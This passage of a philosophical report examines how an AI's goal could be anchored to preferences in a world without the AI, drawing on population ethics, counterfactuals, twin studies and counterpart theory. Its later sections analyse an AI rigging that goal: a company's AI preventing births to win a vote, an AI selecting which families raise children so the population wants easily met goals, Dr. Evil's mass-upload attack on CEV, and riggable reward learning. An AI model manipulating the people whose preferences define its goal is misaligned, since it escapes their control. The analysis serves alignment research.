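Spencer writes $V_{a_j}(a_i)$ for the value of option $a_i$ if the chooser takes option $a_j$. In what Hare calls strong actualism, the people who actually exist judge every option, so $a_j$ is always the option taken and the standard changes with the choice. In weak actualism, the people whom an option would bring into existence judge that option. On this view, Jack condemns creating Jack and Jane condemns creating Jane, so Kate has no permissible option.

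Now let $a_0$ be the option of the AI never acting, and put preferences in place of interests. The running anchor ranks every option by

$$V_{a_0}(a_i),$$

whatever the AI goes on to do. Because the standard stays fixed, the AI cannot end up like Kate, with a verdict that flips when it acts on it. This is a real advantage over counting the actual population. But the snapshot anchor has it too, since its counted group never changes either, so it gives no special support to people who are never born.

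Gustafsson raises a further problem for actualism. A chooser first decides whether Bob will exist alongside Alice. Without Bob, Alice has a well-being of 3. If the chooser creates Bob, they must then either give Alice 2 and Bob 5 or give Alice 4 and Bob 1. Once Bob exists he counts, so a chooser who adds up well-being will pick the first option. Foreseeing this, the chooser doesn't create Bob, because Alice is then the only person who counts and she prefers 3 to 2. By following actualism at both steps, the chooser leaves the only person who counts with 3 when she could have had 4.

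Gustafsson takes this as a reason to count merely possible people. A possibilist would create Bob and give Alice 2 and Bob 5, which is the highest total. An AI anchored to Alice alone would also avoid the problem, but in a less attractive way. It would create Bob and give Alice 4 and Bob 1. Bob would be a missing person and, like Ines, would have no weight in the choice that determined how he lived.

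Hare's own proposal needs people who are never born for a different purpose, because, as his homepage, *Caspar Hare*, explains, we sometimes have to compare your life with the life of whoever would have existed in your place. Philosophers call harm to whoever fits a description *de dicto* harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with a couple who sign a contract to produce a child as a slave. Without the contract, they would have had a different, free child. By signing, they make "the child produced by the couple" worse off, although no particular child is worse off. Parfit objected that no familiar moral principle leads from a fact about a description to the conclusion that the couple acted wrongly.

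Even if Hare is right, the free child in this example makes no claim on anyone. We use her life as a comparison to see what is wrong with the enslaved child's life, and any complaint belongs to the child who exists.

### What could the never-born claim?

People who never exist can still matter. Spencer imagines creating someone called Misery, whose life would be miserable. Creating her would be wrong. If we refrain, it seems just as true that creating her would have been wrong, even though nobody then exists whom we have spared. Strong actualism gets this case wrong. Pummer also thinks it would be a mistake to ignore the welfare of merely possible people.

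Suppose the designers accept possibilism and count everyone's interests equally, whether or not they come to exist. The well-being of the seventy baseline-only islanders still can't affect whether the AI should keep the forest or build the harbour thirty years after the switch, because none of the seventy exists in either outcome. Possibilism might give them a complaint about the AI's being switched on, because their existence depended on that choice, but it doesn't give them one about what the AI does with the island afterwards.

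To give them that vote, the designers would have to believe that a preference counts even when nothing it concerns can affect the life of the person who has it. Many people believe this about the dead, and try to respect their wishes about their funerals and property. But actual people once had those wishes, and their relatives may have promised to honour them.

A suggestion of this kind appears in the discussion under the Arbital entry, where a commenter invents five people who disagree about whom a superintelligence should serve. Alice wants equal weight for everyone now living, and Dennis wants it for every human who has ever lived. Evelyn, who has many children, wants weight for "the people who would have existed in future generations." The commenter presents Evelyn's view as one of many plausible alternatives, without arguing for it, and thinks none of them is so obvious that everyone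 would settle on it.

The same commenter suggests that if the purpose is to get people to cooperate over AI rather than fight over it, the natural approach is to give each person enough influence that they have no reason to break away. By that standard, Evelyn's people should get none, because they can't break away. The Arbital entry reaches the same result out of concern for fairness among people in the current political process. But it allows CEV to give others weight if living people would decide on reflection that they deserve it. Evelyn could use her own share of influence to benefit the never-born, much as a vegan could use hers to protect animals.

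### Should an AI gain from births it prevents?

A better argument for counting the never-born is about the AI's incentives. Suppose a shipping company owns the island's AI and wants the harbour, and the AI predicts that the next generation would mostly favour the forest. If only living people count, the company benefits from anything that keeps that generation from being born, such as building homes too small for children. Without that generation's seventy people, a 67–53 majority for the forest becomes a 28–22 majority for the harbour, even before the AI counts any newcomers.

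If the seventy count whether or not they are born, the company gains nothing by reducing the number of births, because their 45 preferences for X stay in the sum. Otherwise, the 22 survivors who want the forest would lose it because the AI had got rid of the people who would have voted with them. Those survivors exist, so this argument doesn't require anyone to be wronged by not being born.

But the snapshot anchor gives the same protection without counting anyone who never exists. It ignores all later births and deaths, so the company can't change the result by influencing either. The company could still exploit the other three rules. If the AI counts only shared people still living, seven deaths among the harbour's supporters would give the forest a majority. If it counts everyone in either world, the company can't remove baseline votes but can add new ones, and fifteen extra harbour supporters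 would overturn the forest's 67–53 majority. If it counts only the actual population, the company can both remove votes and add them.

Designers who want to keep the AI's influence out of the count therefore have to choose between the snapshot anchor and the running anchor. The argument from incentives gives no reason to prefer either.

Counting the never-born would not always stop the company either. Its AI could leave births alone and predict that the seventy would have loved the harbour, and nobody could check the prediction. An AI whose only goal was to serve the baseline population would have no reason to cheat, but it would also have no reason to prevent births for the company's sake. Counting the never-born is most useful against an AI that is only partly anchored, but such an AI might also skew its predictions.

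The designers could try a narrower rule that counts baseline-only people only if the AI prevented their births on purpose. But it would be hard to tell when the AI had done so, because ordinary decisions change who is born in nearly every case as a side effect. If two hospital rotas worked equally well, an AI could choose the one that led to the births of people whose preferences suited it better, and its choice would look the same as any other.

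### Claimants and evidence

So far this report has treated the seventy baseline-only islanders as claimants, people whose preferences count because they are theirs. The islanders could instead serve as evidence of what humans want when the AI has not influenced them, like the control group in a drug trial. Patients in that group show what would have happened without the drug, but they get no say in how doctors treat the patients who take it.

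The objection that nobody is wronged doesn't apply to this use. A doctor who learns from a control group owes its members no more than she owes any other patient, and she could also learn from imaginary patients if she could predict how they would fare.

The forest wins by 67 to 53 if the preferences are votes, but the same numbers are less decisive as evidence. Suppose those 120 people were a random sample of humans whom the AI had not influenced. About 56% of them favour the forest, and the usual 95% interval is 47% to 65%, so most such humans might still prefer the harbour. Each additional person also adds another claim, but may add no new evidence. If the AI already knew what uninfluenced people thought about forests, it would learn nothing from another thousand of them.

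The AI never observes the seventy. It infers their opinions from what it knows about people it has observed, so they aren't a sample. Similarly, a pollster who invents seventy respondents based on last year's survey doesn't have a larger survey. Working through an imagined case can still be informative, just as a long calculation can surprise the person doing it, but imagining more islanders doesn't reduce the uncertainty in the assumptions.

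The fifty shared people have baseline preferences of their own, so the AI has little need to infer theirs from the seventy. It would most obviously use the seventy's preferences to infer those of the eighty missing people. Of those eighty, 80% want the harbour, compared with 36% of the seventy. If the AI persuaded the eighty to want it, perhaps it should discount their opinions. But thirty years of the AI's government may also have brought more trade to the island and made a harbour more useful. In that case the eighty would be right to want one, and the seventy would be judging from conditions that no longer apply. The AI can't tell from the gap of 44 percentage points how much is due to persuasion and how much to changed circumstances.

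Suppose the designers compromise. For each missing person, the AI gives weight $w$ to the split among the seventy and weight $1-w$ to the split among the missing people themselves. With the 22 shared supporters of the forest included, its total support in the actual population of 130 is

$$22+80\left[(1-w)\frac{16}{80}+w\,\frac{45}{70}\right]\approx 38+35.4\,w.$$

The forest needs more than 65 to win, which requires $w$ above about 0.76. It wins by roughly 73 to 57 at $w=1$ and loses by 92 to 38 at $w=0$. No baseline-only person has a vote in this calculation, but at $w=1$ their predicted opinions completely replace those of eighty living people, whether or not we call those predictions evidence. Ignoring the seventy baseline-only people wrongs nobody, but replacing Ines's opinions with theirs might wrong her.

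A more modest use avoids this. The AI could treat the gap between the two groups as a warning and look into how the eighty came to want a harbour. It might find that it had shown them forecasts of the harbour's profits but never mentioned how the forest helped the fishing. It could then give them the missing information and ask again. The final count would include the eighty's preferences but not the seventy's. But the AI would be investigating its own influence, and the eighty would be hearing the correction from the source that misled them.

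## Can a missing person be given preferences in the no-AI world?

We often ask what someone would have wanted in circumstances that never arose, so a designer who is unwilling to leave Ines out could ask this about her. Suppose her parents met only because of the AI. Her mother, Rosa, grew up in the valley. Her father, Emil, comes from a port 900 kilometres away where people speak another language, and he moved to the valley because the AI recommended him for a job repairing the bridge there. In the baseline world, Rosa marries a neighbour and Emil never leaves the port. What would Ines have wanted done about the dam if the AI had never acted?

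### Three readings of the question

The philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed the standard account of such questions in the late 1960s and early 1970s. Take the sentence "If I had dropped this glass, it would have broken." To test it, we consider possible worlds, meaning complete ways history could have gone, in which I drop the glass. Most of these are irrelevant, such as the ones where somebody has covered the floor with mattresses. We look at those that otherwise differ least from the actual world, and the sentence is true if the glass breaks there. In a simplified form, "if $A$ had happened, $C$ would have happened" is true when

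$$f(A)\subseteq C,$$

where $f(A)$ is the set of nearest worlds in which $A$ happens and $C$ stands for all the worlds in which $C$ happens. Stalnaker assumes there is always exactly one nearest world, while Lewis allows several to tie.

To evaluate "If the AI had never acted, Ines would have opposed the dam," we look at the nearest world in which the AI never acted. That is the baseline world, where Ines doesn't exist and so can't oppose the dam.

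The question of what she thinks in the baseline world seems to have no answer, because she doesn't exist there. Her term in the AI's sum would then be undefined.

A logician might say instead that every answer is true. If a shelf holds no books, then every book on it is in Latin, and every book on it is also in Greek. Likewise, because Ines has no wishes in the baseline world, all her wishes there are for the dam and all of them are against it. Software can behave the same way. Suppose the designers forbid the AI to act against any baseline preference of a person it affects. A program that checks this rule for Ines goes through an empty list, finds no violation and approves the dam. It would approve the demolition of her house for the same reason. A century after switch-on, missing people could make up over 99% of the population. The rule would then protect almost nobody, but an auditor could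 still find that the AI had never broken it.

Lewis's account would lead to the same triviality if Ines could not have existed without the AI, because it counts "if $A$, then $C$" as true whenever $A$ is impossible. But she could have existed without it, since Rosa and Emil could have met by chance and conceived her from the same egg and sperm. This is consistent with Parfit's claim about the timing of conception, which is only that she would not have existed.

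That possibility suggests a more promising reading, in which the designers look to the nearest world where the AI never acted *and* Ines exists anyway. They could then test the sentence "If the AI had never acted and Ines had still been born, she would have opposed the dam." In that world, Ines at least has some opinions for the designers to look for.

### Which childhood?

But Ines could have come to exist in many ways without the AI. Emil might have gone walking in the valley one summer and stayed. Ines would have grown up speaking Rosa's language, on a farm that the dam would flood. Or Rosa might have gone to the port to look for work, and Ines would have grown up speaking Emil's language in a flat where the power failed every week. Or the two might have met once, at a wedding, and given her up for adoption to a family whose religion neither of them shared.

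In each case the child comes from the same egg and sperm, so even someone with strict views about identity can accept that she is Ines. The AI is idle in all three. But on the farm she would probably oppose the dam, and in the flat she would probably want its electricity. We can't tell what she would think in the adoptive family.

Quine gave an example with the same structure. If Bizet, who was French, and Verdi, who was Italian, had been compatriots, would both have been French or both Italian? Neither change seems smaller. On Lewis's account both answers are false, because each fails in some of the nearest worlds. Stalnaker treats each as neither true nor false. If Ines's possible childhoods are likewise equally close to the actual world, neither account gives the AI a preference to serve.

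Roughly, Lewis counts a world as nearer to ours if it avoids large violations of the laws of nature and matches actual history exactly for as long as possible. Once the histories diverge, he gives little or no weight to approximate similarity in particular facts. Here they diverge when the AI is switched on, almost thirty years before Ines is born, so this standard does little to determine which school she would attend or which language she would speak.

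A designer could break the tie by preferring the childhood most like the one Ines really had. But the AI recommended her father for his job, and it may also have planned her school's lessons and kept the valley's railway open. Preserving more of her actual life therefore also preserves more of the AI's influence.

Averaging over the possible childhoods doesn't avoid the choice either. Suppose Ines would oppose the dam with probability 0.9 if she grew up on the farm and 0.3 if she grew up in the flat. The probability that she opposes it is 0.78 with 80% of the weight on the farm, and 0.42 with 80% on the flat. Whoever sets the weights decides whether she probably opposes the dam, and they can't base the weights on the baseline world, because Ines has no childhood there.

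The method becomes stranger when designers apply it to everyone. If they consider each missing person separately, Ines gets one imaginary world and her husband gets another, in which she may not exist. If they look for a single world where the AI is idle and all the missing people exist, millions of couples in it have to meet and conceive at exactly the right moments by luck. By the second century, the simplest history that produces all those births might be one in which people and accidents did nearly everything the AI did. Its inhabitants would have had much the same influences as people in the actual world.

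### How much would her genes settle?

Ines would still have the same genes whether she grew up on the farm, in the flat or with the adoptive family. If genes largely determined people's values, her childhood would matter less, and the AI could predict roughly what she would want in each case.

Researchers usually estimate the influence of genes by comparing twins. Kleppesto, Czajkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Attachment and Political Personality are Heritable and Distinct Systems*, explain the logic. Identical twins share all their genes, and fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If identical twins resemble each other more in some attitude, the method attributes the extra resemblance to genes. It attributes any remaining resemblance to the environment the twins share, and the differences between identical twins to experiences only one of them had.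 In the simplest version,

$$h^2=2(r_{\text{identical}}-r_{\text{fraternal}}),$$

where each $r$ is the correlation between twins of that kind and $h^2$, the heritability, is the share of the variation between people that goes with genetic differences. If identical twins correlated at 0.60 and fraternal twins at 0.35, genes would account for 50% of the variation, the shared environment for 10% and individual experience for 40%.

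Since the 1970s, large studies of adult twins and their relatives have suggested that genetic differences account for 30% to 60% of the variation in social and political attitudes. Data on over 12,000 pairs of twins, from nine studies in five democracies over four decades, show some genetic contribution to ideology on every measure except a question that used the phrase "Left–Right".

*Genes, Culture and Conservatism* reviews several estimates that use versions of the same questionnaire on conservatism. In a large Australian sample, identical twins' scores correlated at 0.60 for men and 0.64 for women. The Virginia 30,000, a study of twins and their relatives, gave a heritability of 0.65 for men and 0.45 for women. The Minnesota Study of Twins Reared Apart gave 0.56.

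The evidence points the same way for values closer to morality. Kleppesto and colleagues questioned Norwegian twins born between 1945 and 1960, including 708 complete pairs. They asked about trust in other people, altruistic acts such as giving blood, and two political dispositions, a preference for traditional authority and a preference for hierarchy between groups. They found that both political dispositions were heritable and shared some of their genetic influences with trust and altruism.

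The Minnesota study comes closest to the question about Ines, because the Ines who lives in the valley and the Ines who might have grown up in the port are like identical twins separated by adoption. On the simplest model, their scores for conservatism would correlate at about 0.56. If the actual Ines is one standard deviation more conservative than average, the best guess for the other Ines is 0.56 standard deviations above average, but the uncertainty around that guess is 83% of the uncertainty for a stranger. Assuming the scores follow a normal distribution, the other Ines would be less conservative than average about one time in four.

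Knowing exactly how her genes had affected her would help more, but would still leave 66% of the original uncertainty. Nobody can yet read such effects reliably from a genome. Researchers searched the genomes of more than 11,000 Australians and Swedes for variants linked to political ideology and found none that were statistically significant in the combined sample. The genetic influence probably comes from thousands of variants with tiny effects.

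Even these figures make the method look better than it is. Heritability describes differences within a population, so a heritability of 0.56 doesn't mean that Ines got 56% of her conservatism from her parents' genes and the rest from her childhood. The same genes could account for a larger share of the variation in a country where everyone had similar schooling and a smaller share where schooling varied a lot. The estimates also assume that identical twins don't have more similar environments than fraternal twins in ways that affect their politics. Critics dispute this, and if they are right, some of the apparent genetic influence comes from people treating identical twins more alike.

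*Genes, Culture and Conservatism* also reviews work by Eaves and colleagues, who found signs of genetic influence on conservatism only after about age 20. Differences among younger people seemed to come from their environment. Parents give their children both genes and a home. To help separate these influences, Kandler, Instinske and Bell (2025), in *Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation*, analysed data on 1,198 pairs of German twins, in groups with average ages of 15, 21 and 27, along with 2,016 parents and 435 other siblings. If genetic influence on values does grow with age, an AI would know least about what the youngest missing people would have wanted.

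Twin studies compare people who live in the same society, and this is their most serious limitation for anchoring. A shift that moved everyone's opinions equally would leave the correlations between twins unchanged. If thirty years of the AI's government had made the whole population more tolerant of dams, a twin study could still give the same heritability as before. The AI might learn from the study that Ines would be more traditional than most people around her, but not what those people would believe in a world without the AI, or whether the tradition there would be to leave rivers alone or to dam them.

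### Finding a stand-in

Because Ines's own preferences in the baseline world are hard to determine, the designers could use Lewis's theory of counterparts to look for someone else there to represent her. Meacham's *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations* explains the theory with the example of Bob, who could have been a plumber. On Lewis's theory, this is true if some other possible world contains a plumber who resembles Bob closely enough in the relevant respects to be his counterpart, even if Bob himself doesn't exist there.

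The relevant respects depend on the conversation. When someone argues that a child's origins are essential to who she is, only a person from the same egg and sperm counts as her counterpart. When a parent says "if we'd waited, she would have had a better start", a child conceived later can count. Lewis thought both speakers could be right, because "what you say makes itself true, if at all possible."

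This flexibility appeals to philosophers who want to say that a choice like Parfit's Depletion harms someone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wrigley rejects a strict genetic account of identity and uses Lewis's counterparts for this purpose. A later, healthier child can be a counterpart of the child a couple actually has, so we can say that the actual child could have been healthier.

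For an AI, the same flexibility is a problem. Ines's stand-in could be Clara, the eldest child of Rosa and the neighbour, who lives on the farm and opposes the dam. It could also be Emil's eldest son, who lives in the port and wants the dam's electricity. If temperament matters most, it could be a schoolteacher on another continent who has never heard of the valley. An AI or a designer with a view about the dam could determine the outcome by choosing which kind of resemblance counts.

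Wolf (2009), in *Do Future Persons Presently Have Alternate Possible Identities?*, argues more directly that the same child could have had different genes. He points out that identical twins are two people, so genes can't be all there is to identity. He adds that gene therapy doesn't turn a patient into somebody else. If it did, she could refuse to pay the hospital on the grounds that another person had ordered the treatment. He then asks you to imagine that your parents had a child on your birthday who looked and behaved exactly like you, but whose genes differed in a way only a laboratory could detect. He asks why that difference should make the child someone else when a differently shaped nose would not.

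Wolf concludes that identity is vague and that how we should draw its boundaries depends on our purpose. If a will leaves money to "Mitzi and John's fourth child", it doesn't matter when they conceive that child or from which egg. For moral questions, he thinks we should identify future people just as loosely, by the position they will occupy. A man who rolls boulders down a mountain for fun owes it to whoever is on the path below to stop, even if he knows nothing else about who they are.

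Parfit had rejected as absurd a related view, that being his mother's second child made him who he was. On that view, if she had not conceived a child when she conceived him, he would have been his own younger sister, who was in fact her third child. Wolf replies that his own view doesn't imply this, only that Parfit's place in the family matters for some purposes, such as inheriting under a will that mentions a second child.

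Hare's idea that an act can harm whoever fits a description gets a similar result without claiming that the two children are the same person. In an example that Wolf quotes, Mary conceives a damaged child, Mariette, when she could have waited and conceived a healthy one. Hare points out that everyone can complain that Mary made the world worse, but only Mariette can complain as Mary's child. Wolf traces the idea back to a 1983 suggestion by Douglas MacLean.

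We can use descriptions to find stand-ins for some missing people. "The child Marta and her husband conceived that week" fits both Marta's actual son and her daughter in the baseline world, so the daughter could stand in for the son. But "Rosa and Emil's first child" fits nobody in the baseline world, because Rosa and Emil never meet there. Wolf borrows David Velleman's example of a castaway who throws a bottle into the sea with a note promising a reward to "you", the finder. If nobody finds the bottle, "you" refers to no one.

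Couples become harder to match with each generation. Marta's son marries a woman who married someone else in the baseline world, so their children match no one there under a description like "the first child of this couple". A looser description, such as "her mother's first child", would still match Ines to Clara. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a reason to doubt this kind of match. One can construct a theory on which your father's first child could have been you even if he had never met your mother and had a very different child at a very different time, but it is unclear what would justify accepting that theory.

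Wolf's own standard also counts against using Clara's preferences for Ines. He says that our purpose should decide which conception of identity we use. His purpose is to work out who has a claim when we ruin the climate, and a person's place in the sequence of generations is enough for that. Anchoring is meant to find out what Ines would have wanted, and being Rosa's first child settles very little about that.

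### Matching eighty people with seventy

Wolf leaves open how his view should deal with choices that change how many people exist, but Meacham has a procedure for such choices. His theory compares options by the harm they do, and he illustrates it with Parfit's case of a girl who has a child at fourteen. Suppose that the child's well-being is 5, and that a child born to her at twenty-one would have had 10. Having a child at fourteen then does 5 units of harm if the two children are counterparts, and none if they aren't.

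Meacham makes them counterparts by pairing as many people as possible. For each option, the chooser maps the people in the world it would lead to onto the people in each alternative world, following four conditions:

1. Each person has at most one counterpart in the other world, and no two people share one.
2. Everyone who exists before the choice has a counterpart with exactly the same past.
3. As many people as possible have counterparts.
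4. Among the pairings that meet the other conditions, the chooser uses one that makes the harm of the option as small as possible.

The harm to a person is how far her actual well-being falls short of the highest well-being that she or any of her counterparts would have under any available option. Her well-being counts as zero in a world where she has no counterpart. The chooser then adds up the harms to each person.

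This example covers only the people alive on the island thirty years after switch-on, and the choice is whether to let the AI act. The fifty shared people existed before the choice, so each is paired with herself. The actual world also has eighty missing people, and the baseline world has seventy baseline-only people. Under Condition 3, seventy of the eighty missing people have a counterpart and the other ten have none.

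Suppose forty of the missing people have a well-being of 8, the other forty have 6, and all seventy baseline-only people have 7. Ten missing people then have no counterpart. A missing person at 8 has no shortfall with or without a counterpart. One at 6 falls short by 1 if she has a counterpart, but by nothing if she has none, because Meacham's rule counts her absence as zero. The pairing therefore leaves ten of the people at 6 unmatched, which minimizes the harm of letting the AI act, at 30 units. Leaving ten of the people at 8 unmatched instead would raise the total to 40.

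So the people without a counterpart come from the worse-off half of the newcomers. The procedure doesn't determine which ten of those forty they are, but that doesn't matter for Meacham's purpose because every choice gives the same total.

The same procedure can be used in the other direction to measure the harm of keeping the AI off. All seventy baseline-only people get counterparts among the eighty. Pairing forty of them with the people at 6 and thirty with people at 8 gives the lowest total harm, again 30 units, and leaves ten of the people at 8 unpaired. Meacham warns that the counterpart relation need not be the same in both directions, so a missing person's counterpart may have someone else as her own counterpart.

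### From welfare to wishes

Meacham designed his procedure to compare how well people's lives go. An AI designer might hope to use the same pairs to fill in missing preferences, by giving each of the seventy matched newcomers the preferences her stand-in has in the baseline.

On the island, this doesn't change the outcome. Of the seventy baseline-only people, 45 want to keep the forest and 25 want the harbour. However the AI pairs them with the newcomers they represent, they cast the same votes they would have cast if there had been no newcomers. With the fifty shared people included, the forest wins by 67 to 53, the same result as under the running anchor.

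The ten unmatched people can't change the result either. If the AI counts their actual preferences and all ten want the harbour, the forest still wins by 67 to 63. Giving them the average view of the seventy instead widens the margin.

The pairing does affect how well each person's stand-in reflects her views. Sixteen of the eighty newcomers want the forest and 64 want the harbour. If the AI pairs people to maximize agreement, 41 of the seventy matched newcomers have a stand-in who agrees with them. The worst pairing gives only nine. The total is 45 to 25 in both cases, so nobody could tell from the result whether most newcomers had a stand-in who agreed with them or hardly any did. We should expect some disagreement if the AI has influenced the newcomers, but that can't explain why a newcomer should be assigned one stand-in's views rather than another's.

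If there are fewer missing people than baseline-only people, the pairing can decide the outcome. Suppose the island had only fifty newcomers. Twenty of the seventy baseline-only people would then represent nobody. If all twenty supported the forest, the harbour would win by 53 to 47. If they all supported the harbour, the forest would win by 67 to 33. Meacham's conditions don't favour either pairing, because all seventy have the same well-being and so are interchangeable for measuring harm, even though they want different things.

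A stand-in's welfare can be useful even if she is nothing like the person she represents. When a court compensates an injured carpenter for lost earnings, it can estimate her loss from what other carpenters of her age earn, whatever their opinions. But the court wouldn't decide how she should vote by asking how those carpenters vote, because her vote is supposed to express what she wants.

The AI could look for closer matches. Meacham allows that one could add further matching conditions before the step that minimises harm, so that the pairs look more like the same person. A designer could ask for the same language, the same region and as many of the same relatives as possible. But the designer can't use the most obvious condition, similar values, because Ines has no baseline values to match, and matching her actual values would bring back the influence that anchoring is meant to exclude.

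Knowing a relative's preferences helps only a little. Clara is Ines's half-sister, so they share about a quarter of the genes that vary between people. With a heritability of 0.56 for conservatism, genes alone would give their scores a correlation of about 0.14. Knowing Clara's score would then reduce the uncertainty about what Ines's would have been by only 1%. Having the same mother and growing up in the same valley would strengthen the resemblance, but only if the designers had already decided that Ines would have grown up there.

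### Does a representative need to resemble anyone?

A defender of stand-ins could reply that this standard is too strict. Voters don't expect a member of parliament to share their genes or to have had their childhood. A parliament can represent a country well enough if its range of opinion roughly matches the country's. Similarly, the AI need not find the one person in the baseline world who would speak for Ines. It could give the missing people, as a group, the mix of preferences that similar people have in that world.

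This reply deals with several of the difficulties. The AI no longer has to choose a childhood for each person or decide which ten newcomers go unmatched, since it can scale the mix of preferences to fit the number of missing people. The reply also makes better use of the twin studies, because they describe populations. Errors about individuals partly cancel out, as they do under the running anchor. The reply extends naturally to anchoring the AI to a population's whole range of values, without stand-ins.

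For the dam, the AI could use the people who live in the valley in the baseline world. They know the river, and the AI hasn't persuaded them of anything. If nearly all of them would oppose the dam, that is a reason to think Ines's opposition isn't the AI's doing. This is probably the best use for stand-ins, but it treats them as evidence about Ines. Using them to replace her vote would be harder to defend. If 70% of the baseline valley would oppose the dam, the AI would count 0.7 of an objection for Ines, who objects completely, and the same for her neighbour who wants the dam built.

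The result also depends on which people count as similar. Perhaps the railway closed in the baseline world and most young families left, so the people still in the valley are old and have no use for new electricity. The designers could match by age and look at forty-year-olds in other valleys, or match by occupation and look at people in the port. Each choice gives a different mix of preferences. Someone has to choose which similarities matter for groups, just as they did for individual stand-ins.

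Sometimes the baseline world contains no similar group. Suppose a teacher born in the AI's third year founds a religion whose followers believe that rivers must run freely to the sea, and sixty years later it has forty million members. The teacher is a missing person, so the religion doesn't exist in the baseline world, and no weighting of the baseline population will produce its members' views in the right proportion. The AI could assign the members the opinions of the communities their grandparents belonged to, but it would then be treating their conversion as a result of its own influence, even if it had never discussed rivers with them.

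## Why not count people born later by the preferences they actually have?

Stand-ins and imagined childhoods both replace what Ines says about the dam with somebody's guess. The obvious repair is to take her at her word. Shared people would still count by their baseline preferences, which the AI can't influence, and missing people would count by the preferences they actually have. At time $t$ the AI would rank histories by

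$$U_t^{\text{mixed}}(w)=\sum_{i\in A_t\cap B}V_i^{\text{base}}(w)+\sum_{i\in A_t\setminus B}V_i^{\text{actual}}(w),$$

where $A_t$ is the set of people alive in the actual world at $t$ and $B$ is everyone who ever lives in the baseline world. Call this the mixed rule.

On the island, the mixed rule gives each of the eighty newcomers their own vote and gives none to people who are never born. The harbour wins by 92 to 38.

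The rule treats some people oddly. Suppose two brothers, one born a year before the switch and the other a few years after it, have both come to favour the harbour because of the AI's profit forecasts. The AI disregards the elder brother's new preference, because without the forecasts he would still favour the forest, but it counts the younger brother's in full. Designers might accept that unfairness, but a more serious problem is that the AI can now help to choose its own goal by influencing what people born later prefer.

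### A generation that is easier to serve

If the newcomers' views were reversed, so that 64 wanted the forest and 16 the harbour, the result would change from 92–38 for the harbour to 86–44 for the forest. Switching 28 newcomers from the harbour to the forest would be enough to give the forest a majority. The AI can't change the votes of the fifty survivors, which follow the baseline world, but it has had thirty years to affect who the newcomers are and what they want.

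The AI might do so if some wishes are easier to satisfy than others. Suppose keeping the forest is simple and worth 10 to each person who wants it. The bay keeps silting up, so the best harbour the AI can build is worth only 6 to each person who wants one. People gain nothing from a policy they oppose. With the newcomers as they are, the AI does best by building the harbour, which scores 92 × 6 = 552. With the newcomers' preferences reversed, keeping the forest scores 86 × 10 = 860. If the designers tell the AI to maximise its score over the years, it has a reason to bring about the newcomers with reversed preferences.

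It could do this through the schools, with many trips to the forest and few lessons on trade. It could also do it without changing any child's upbringing, by deciding which families get homes large enough for children. Suppose children agree with their parents about the bay three times in four. If all eighty newcomers come from families that favour the forest, about 60 of them will favour it too, and the forest wins by about 82 to 48. If they all come from families that favour the harbour, the harbour wins by about 88 to 42.

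Choosing the population is a form of manipulation, because the AI steers the group that gives it instructions towards the instructions it can most easily carry out. Manipulation usually means getting round a person's judgement to change what she wants. In both cases here, no islander's preferences have changed, and nobody has heard a lie or come under pressure. The AI has changed what the group wants by changing who is in it, so interviewing each newcomer about her childhood would reveal nothing wrong.

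Populations can also drift this way without anyone intending it. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models two populations that affect each other's growth. Some humans in the model find out which AI systems have helped people and restore those systems first after a failure. The burden of doing this falls on them, but everyone shares the benefit, so natural selection can favour humans who don't bother. The AI systems in this model don't take their goals from a count of human preferences, but an AI under the mixed rule would, and a population that had lost its most careful members might ask less of it.

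As missing people replaced shared people, the baseline world would protect less of the goal, until the AI could influence almost all of it.

### Dr. Evil's trillion votes

Wei Dai's *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit* (2010) illustrates this weakness in a goal that counts people with a story set in 2045. The Singularity Institute, the research group behind CEV, is a week away from running it. A rival, Dr. Evil, can't build a superintelligence in time, but he can scan his own brain and store it as software. CEV gives all humans equal weight, and an uploaded human would presumably count as human. A trillion copies of Dr. Evil would therefore leave everyone else with less than 1% of the weight.

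He has storage for only a few hundred uploads. A trillion identical copies would compress to little more than the size of one, but CEV might not count identical copies as separate people. So he gives each copy one unique experience before archiving it. The copies still have nearly everything in common, so they compress enough to barely fit.

One commenter on the story suggested stopping him by giving a cluster of similar minds little more weight than a single mind. Another compared this to an election with one vote per party, in which a handful of eccentrics would have almost as much influence as the Democrats. A third proposed that the AI commit to destroying the copies of anyone who copied himself a trillion times, arguing that this would deter the attempt and so increase utility. Dai asked whose utility it would increase, given that Dr. Evil already had 99% of the weight, and the commenter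 withdrew the idea. Once the AI counts the copies, it judges any remedy mostly by what they want.

Dr. Evil has to make his copies before the AI starts, because CEV is a snapshot anchor and later copies would have no weight. The mixed rule has no such deadline, and no villain is needed, because the AI itself can add people for as long as it runs. Ordinary births are slower than copying software, but if uploads count as people, an AI could use the same trick as Dr. Evil.

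### When learning a goal means choosing it

An AI on the mixed rule can shape what a generation wants by how it raises them, then ask every member what she wants and record the answers perfectly. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a child who asks a parent which career to pursue. Banking gives the child a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1, and whichever answer the child gets first becomes the child's goal. If the child knows that the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child chooses a career by choosing whom to ask.

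The general definition covers an agent that takes $n$ actions and makes an observation after each, which together form a complete history $h_n$. A learning process $\rho$ gives a probability for each possible reward function $R$ once the history is complete, so the reward function the agent should expect to have after that history is

$$e_\rho(h_n)=\sum_R P(R\mid h_n,\rho)\,R.$$

Let $\pi$ be the agent's policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, and let $\xi$ be its initial beliefs about its environment. The process is *unriggable* if, from any partial history $h_m$, the quantity

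$$\sum_{h_n}P(h_n\mid h_m,\pi,\xi)\,e_\rho(h_n)$$

is the same for every policy. Otherwise the process is *riggable*. The child who knows what each parent will say has a riggable process, because asking the mother leads to the banker's goal and asking the father leads to the doctor's.

The mixed rule is riggable too. If a policy $\pi$ leads a share $p_\pi$ of the eighty newcomers to want the forest, the forest's expected share of the vote is

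$$\frac{22+80\,p_\pi}{130},$$

which is 29% when one newcomer in five wants it and 66% when four in five do. The AI's survey is accurate in both cases. *learning and manipulating learning*, a post that introduces the paper, describes a coin left on a rock. You can visit it in an hour, and you want to know which side it will show in two hours. Whatever you see on your visit tells you the answer with certainty, which looks like learning, except that you are free to turn the coin over while you are there.

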